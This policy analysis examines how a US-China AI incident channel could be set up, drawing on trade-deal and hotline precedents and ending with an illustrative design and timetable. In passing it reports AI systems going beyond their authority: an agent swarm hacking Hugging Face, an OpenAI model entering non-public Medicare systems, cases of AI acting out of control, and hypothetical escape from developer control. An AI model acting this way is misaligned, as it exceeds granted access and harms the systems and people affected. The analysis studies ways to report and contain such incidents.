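Trump's first trade deal with China is a useful precedent because it was much more exact than anything the two countries have agreed on AI. Under the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. The agreement set separate targets for manufactured goods, farm products, energy and services. If a dispute went unresolved, the complaining side could impose penalties, and the other side could respond only by leaving the agreement.

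Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought about $289 billion of the roughly $502 billion it had promised, or about 58 per cent. This was less than it would have bought by staying at the 2017 level, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. Farm products came closest to their target, and energy fell furthest short.

The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, a major export, explain part of the shortfall. Bown and others also considered the targets unrealistic from the start. The deadline passed at the end of 2021, and the Biden administration imposed no penalty. Washington did not open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, days before new trade talks in which the old failure was useful as a bargaining point.

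China did better on the parts of the deal that its own agencies could carry out. By October 2020 the US government counted that China had kept at least 50 of 57 technical promises on farm trade, such as approving American plants to export meat. Officials could change import rules themselves, but purchases depended on prices and on what companies wanted to buy. An incident channel should likewise be one of the easier promises to keep, at least for receiving alerts, because each government can staff it without anyone else's agreement. Sending alerts is harder because a company may be the first to know about an incident.

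Exact purchase targets let anyone calculate how far China's purchases fell short, although they did not make China buy more. The only comparable measure for the AI dialogue is whether a meeting took place, and it is unclear whether one did.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

The United States and China already have emergency lines, but their record of using them is poor. In 1998 they agreed on a telephone link between their presidents. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said it was a mistake. Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official.

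The two defence ministries opened their own hotline in 2008. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times the Americans had used it, it had rung for hours in an empty room. China also refused to take the American defence secretary's call after the balloon incident of 2023. Its defence ministry said afterwards that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

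There are two common explanations for why crisis calls to China go unanswered. One is that Chinese officials cannot speak to a foreign government in a crisis until their leaders have decided what to say. The other is that Beijing refuses on purpose, because it treats contact as something the other side must earn and suspects that dependable communication would encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast. New equipment would solve neither problem. If the first explanation is right, China could help by giving a duty officer standing permission to receive a warning and confirm receipt.

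China has responded to American outreach when it had something to gain. In October 2020 and January 2021 the most senior American officer, Mark Milley, reached his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also take some encouragement from the two countries' talks on safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But a dispute over Taiwan led to the suspension of the maritime talks from 2022 to 2024, even though the meetings had been regular.

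A warning that a dangerous AI system has escaped its developer's control would be more like Milley's calls than Clinton's, because the government receiving it would want the information and have little reason to ignore the call. In every call that China ignored, the caller wanted to talk. An AI incident channel also depends on a government being willing to report its own country's failure, perhaps before it knows how serious the failure is, and the older hotlines provide little evidence on whether either government would do that.

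## How US-China AI talks could be timed and structured

Most experts who have published advice on the US-China AI dialogue want it to start small. They disagree about what it should cover first, who should run it and how firmly it should bind the two governments. Nearly all of them wrote before the end of November 2026, so they were advising on a meeting that seems not to have taken place.

### What officials should settle first

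Officials can bring their leaders a finished text, a few open points or just a topic. Thorough preparation has the best record in nuclear arms control, and in the Turkish bargaining experiment the pairs that failed to agree had started further apart. Preparing the incident channel mostly means agreeing on definitions. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to warn each other and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

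Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would add a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Without one, the two governments could use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

Chinese officials may leave crisis calls unanswered because they must wait for a decision from the top, which Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says may take days. If so, better definitions will not help, and Xi Jinping himself would have to give duty officers standing permission to confirm receipt of a warning.

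Some people think AI moves too fast for slow preparation, and events in 2026 support them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts some of what happened in the four months between the May summit and the first AI session in September. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June, and the US government restricted foreign access three days later. The company withdrew the model, and the government then lifted the restriction. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If officials had drawn up a list of dangerous capabilities in May, they would have needed to rewrite it by August.

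Although the pace of AI is a good argument against long negotiations over technical limits, it is a weak argument against preparing procedures. Telephone numbers, response times and the form of a first message do not depend on the newest model, so officials could settle them within weeks and revise the list of reportable incidents later.

### One large summit or a series

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also named two new institutions that work between summits, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, but there is no similar board for AI.

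Two papers expect gradual progress in US-China AI talks rather than the comprehensive deal that would justify a single large summit. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, considers a grand bargain to ease the AI rivalry neither realistic nor desirable. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the conditions for broad cooperation are missing, but that regular communication is valuable in itself.

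However, frequent summits do not guarantee work between them. The Fudan analysis predicted that working-level contact would continue from May until the leaders met again in September, but no known AI meeting took place until the week of Xi's visit. Leaders who will meet again soon can also postpone difficult issues, as climate negotiators do every year.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Officials can form that habit more easily than presidents because they can meet when a summit would be politically impossible. Summits can then make both bureaucracies finish something, as the September summit did.

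### Dates for results or dates for reviews

The September texts set a date for an exchange but no goals for it. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said he would like a regular structured dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for both and thought them feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials had not promised either outcome.

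Tying a result to a date also has problems. The Seoul deadline got several AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but many of the frameworks were weak. The companies controlled what they wrote and had no minimum standard to meet. In the Phase One trade deal, China agreed to exact purchase targets and missed them. The government did not fully control what Chinese companies bought.

A firm deadline therefore works well for tasks that one government can do alone and the other can check the same day, such as handing over a list of contacts or answering a test message. It works much less well for defining "serious loss of control", because negotiators in a hurry would probably choose something vague. Setting a date to review a provisional definition would be safer.

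A reluctant government can wait for the next review, as some do in the UN climate talks. Negotiators can make waiting less attractive by deciding beforehand what happens if they disagree. For example, a disputed type of incident could remain reportable until both sides agree to drop it. Either government might refuse such a rule, but its refusal would at least show early on how much it wanted the channel to cover.

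### How narrow the first subject should be

According to American media reports cited by The Wire China, the May summit was to cover three AI topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Proposals since then range from exchanging information to limiting what each country builds.

| Who | First subject | What the governments would do |
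|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage infrastructure | Share methods, without bargaining |
| Singer | Tests for extreme risks | Share methods, within limits |
| Abiri | What developers must do before release | Discuss requirements |
| Paul Triolo, an industry analyst | Cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and non-state actors | Define red lines and manage crises |
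| Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang | Nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure | Keep humans in charge of attacks; Jiang adds red lines and a military hotline |
| Chris McGuire, a former Biden official | AI safety | Accept some limits on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities |

Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to the top of the table, though he also wants to discuss how to keep humans in command, The Straits Times reports. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also supports starting with a narrow agreement, because it lasted by regulating how crews behaved without limiting the size of the fleets.

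A narrow agenda may miss the incident that matters. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Wang Zhiyuan retells the story in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, based on a CNN report of 18 September that relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

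Wang suggests that this scare led to the incident channel, citing a meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng in New York two days after the CNN report. The timing is suggestive but not strong evidence, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold AI talks and neither government has linked the two events. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world prefers imaginary disasters to this real one.

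The episode would fall outside a dialogue about testing new models before release. It also fits poorly with the disease-control model in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), because someone simply believed a wrong answer and nothing spread or escaped. A better way to keep the first subject narrow may be to limit what governments must do rather than which kinds of AI they discuss. If the only duty is to warn, it can cover both a runaway program and a mistaken intelligence report.

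### Whether to keep AI apart from chips and trade

Several American experts want to keep chips out of the AI talks. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude China's access to American models and its preference for open-source ones. McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should not cover them.

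The Fudan University analysis calls chips the most practical and easily checked test of whether both sides are sincere in their AI talks. It is right that outsiders can count chip licences more easily than they can judge intentions. Licences show what Washington will sell, but they don't help outsiders predict whether either government would report an accident.

Linking subjects can also give countries a reason to make and keep promises. In 2015 the threat of sanctions helped produce China's promise on commercial hacking, and trade treaties may work partly because both sides can retaliate. But a quarrel over one subject can then stop work on the other. The US and China have kept a quarrel from stopping talks at least once. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and the New York talks went ahead twelve days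 later.

Fully separating the AI talks from the trade talks is probably impossible, because Bessent and He run both. Safety and trade also overlap in China's own policy. Two ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A more realistic aim would be a written promise to keep the channel staffed during trade disputes and not to make any step on AI wait for one on tariffs or chips.

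### Who should be in the room

The 2024 Geneva talks went badly partly because the delegations did not match. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted export controls lifted.

The mismatch could recur. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share responsibility for AI. Bessent leads for the United States partly because David Sacks left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. They advise Washington to send someone of equal rank if China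 does send such a senior official, and to bring technical experts as well.

Rank matters more on the Chinese side, where Chan says officials need a "green light from the top". Engineers meeting without one might be unable to decide anything, while Bessent and He could approve a procedure that neither understands. One compromise is for Bessent and He to give the instructions and for technical officials to run the sessions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could lead the American side. China has no single equivalent, but it has people who could take part, such as those at Shanghai AI Lab, which has run its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

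Military incidents involving AI need their own contacts. The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI error sends aircraft towards a ship, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI line or the military one. They would be wise to use both, given the military hotline's record.

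Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were a key missing element. Singer wants Washington to work closely with AI developers while remembering that they have their own interests. Developers could help write the technical questions and report incidents without joining the talks.

### What kind of text

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covers the incident channel in a single sentence. The two governments could replace their separate September statements with a joint statement, a detailed memorandum or a treaty.

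MacCarthy and Schonander oppose a treaty and even negotiated shared norms. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it finds it useful, whatever the other does. Their model is the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In their view, the two leaders negotiated when and how to announce that policy, not whether to follow it.

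This works well for testing, since an American laboratory benefits from a better test whether or not a Chinese one adopts it. A communication channel, however, is useless unless both sides agree who will answer and how quickly.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the September arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The arrangements would not slow either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they have no enforcement mechanism. A non-binding memorandum with matching Chinese and English texts seems sufficient for this kind of measure. Officials could put the list of incidents and contacts in an annex and revise it without needing their presidents' approval again.

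Either government could ignore such a document. A treaty would be harder to leave, but it would take far longer to complete, and security treaties have a poor record. Specific commitments are likely to help more than legal status, because a government that has agreed to answer within half an hour cannot easily claim to have complied if it answers the next day.

### What each side could check

Neither government can currently inspect the other's most advanced models, and neither would allow such inspections. The channel is easier to check because each side can log who answered and how quickly.

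Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which governments exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones that are already public. Neither side would lose much, and officials would learn whether they classify the same event the same way.

A government could answer every test call but stay silent about a real accident. Later disclosures by companies offer a partial check. EconoTimes reports, based on OpenAI's account, that one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If something similar happened to a Chinese network and the company disclosed it, Beijing could use the dates to check whether Washington had warned it in time.

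This check is likely to work better on the United States than on China. The Chinese companies failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, so they seem unlikely to volunteer accounts of their accidents. Washington would depend more on traces in its own networks, and would face the same attribution problems that followed the 2015 hacking agreement.

### Surviving a change of leaders

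The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the last change of president, and the current dialogue may depend even more on the individual leaders. Bessent says the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Chinese Communist Party is due to choose a new leadership at its congress in autumn 2027, though Xi may well stay.

The channel needs the leaders' support to start, at least in China, but should not need it every month afterwards. Career officials could serve as the contacts, and the two sides could schedule a session soon after each change of government, so that new leaders would have to decide to cancel it.

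An expiry date is another way to force a decision, although New START's led to an extension in 2021 and no agreement in 2026. Expiry dates make more sense for demanding commitments, which a new government should have to reconsider. A hotline for warnings places little burden on either country, so it should stay open unless one of them closes it.

### The case against talking

Sceptics in Washington fear that Beijing will use the talks to delay American restrictions. China's conduct in Geneva and the American decision to pause sanctions in December 2025 give them some grounds for this fear, but the chip rule of November suggests that Washington can still act during talks. Washington can limit the risk by refusing to suspend any measure just because a session is approaching.

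The second fear is that China will learn something valuable. If American experts explain how they find a model's weaknesses, Chinese engineers might use the same methods to extract its secrets. Singer would bar both sides from explaining how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or sharing specialist biological knowledge. Chan's plan to begin with public information is even safer. A warning about an incident doesn't have to explain how the model works.

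Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this would make almost any concession too risky. Yet he proposed the channel eleven days after that report, so he evidently thinks the US can have some communication with China while competing with it.

Chinese observers are similarly suspicious of American motives. The Fudan analysis quotes Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and "roll those out to the world", and concludes that Washington wants to write the rules. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

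The most serious objection is that the channel might fail when someone needs it. The old hotlines give good reason to expect this, and officials who wrongly trust the line could waste an hour waiting for a reply, which could be worse than having no line. That risk is a reason to test the line often and to stop relying on it if it fails.

### An illustrative incident channel

The following example shows how these choices could fit together. It is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

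| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Warn the other side if an AI system acts without authority, or forces act on its mistaken output, and this could affect the other country or its ships, aircraft or troops within 72 hours |
| Named contacts | Two career officials on each side, with a duty desk that is always open |
| First message | What happened, when, what it could affect and whether anyone ordered it; no details of the model |
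| Response time | Send the warning within six hours of learning of the incident, or immediately if forces are moving; confirm receipt within 30 minutes; reply on substance within 24 hours |
| Drills | One unannounced test message a month |
| Review | Every six months, with both sides' logs on the table |

The threshold has to exclude most incidents, because duty desk staff would soon stop reading the reports if they received all of them. According to Wang, the British research group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day.

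The Australian intrusion would not meet the threshold for a warning, because it affected neither the US nor China, though Australia would have its own reasons to want one. The attack on Hugging Face might meet it, since Chinese developers publish models there. The rule has a gap, because it would never have required a warning about the cargo ship. While the aircraft were on their way, nobody knew that the AI had made a mistake, and once the senior analyst found the error, the operation stopped and the danger was over. A second rule could send such near misses to the six-monthly review, just as the American and Soviet navies discussed their incidents every year. Washington might still refuse to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

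Governments also need a reason to report incidents. Suppose a government that stays silent has a probability p of suffering harm L, because the incident spreads or the other side takes it for an attack. Reporting causes harm R through embarrassment. The government is better off reporting if p × L is greater than R, or when p is above R/L. If L is 10 and R is 1, it will report any incident with more than a 10 per cent chance of causing serious trouble. If the other side uses reports to justify sanctions and R rises to 4, it will stay silent unless the chance exceeds 40 per cent. The memorandum should therefore say that a report cannot itself be grounds for sanctions, while leaving governments free to act on evidence from elsewhere.

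The calendar starts at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Date | Scheduled event | What happens on the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Trump and Xi order the procedures and let duty officers confirm receipt without permission |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce ends unless the two sides extend it | Nothing, so that a tariff dispute cannot hold up the channel |
| 31 January | Six American companies owe minimum internal standards under the White House Accord | Washington asks each to name a person who will report incidents |
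| 1 March | China's annual legislative session is about to begin | The two sides exchange contacts and open the line |
| March to August | None needed | Six monthly drills |
| 1 September | The UN General Assembly's leaders' week follows later that month | First review |
| Autumn | Chinese Communist Party congress | Drills continue; China confirms or replaces its contacts |
| November | Asia-Pacific summit in Vietnam | If the leaders meet, they take up one point that the review left open |
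| 1 March 2028 | None needed | Second review |

Six drills are enough to expose an unreliable line. If officials answered only 60 per cent of calls on time, their chance of passing all six would be about 5 per cent (0.6⁶). The drills are a weaker test of how the line would work in a political crisis, when someone may order the duty officer not to answer. On this timetable, the fourth review would fall on 1 March 2029, about six weeks after the next American president takes office.

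### If a summit is cancelled

If a dispute over Taiwan led Trump and Xi to cancel their November 2027 meeting in Vietnam, the next drill would still take place that month, because it doesn't depend on the leaders. The unresolved point from September would go to Bessent and He or wait for the March review. If the leaders had kept the power to approve every change in person, the whole revision would have to wait for a summit that hadn't been scheduled.

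Some harm would remain. Officials work harder when they know their president will ask about the result, and a long gap between summits could make the channel a low priority for both governments.

China might go further and suspend the channel, as it did with the maritime safety talks in 2022. The November and December drills would go unanswered. Washington would know by the end of the year that it could not rely on the line, and could arrange to send warnings through embassies and military attachés instead. It would be much worse to discover the problem during an emergency.

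Cancelling the Miami meeting would do more damage than cancelling the one in Vietnam, because Miami is where Xi is scheduled to give Chinese duty officers permission to answer without clearance. Bessent and He could still order the procedures and open the line on 1 March. But the officers would probably wait for instructions, and in the first drills their replies would arrive hours or days late.
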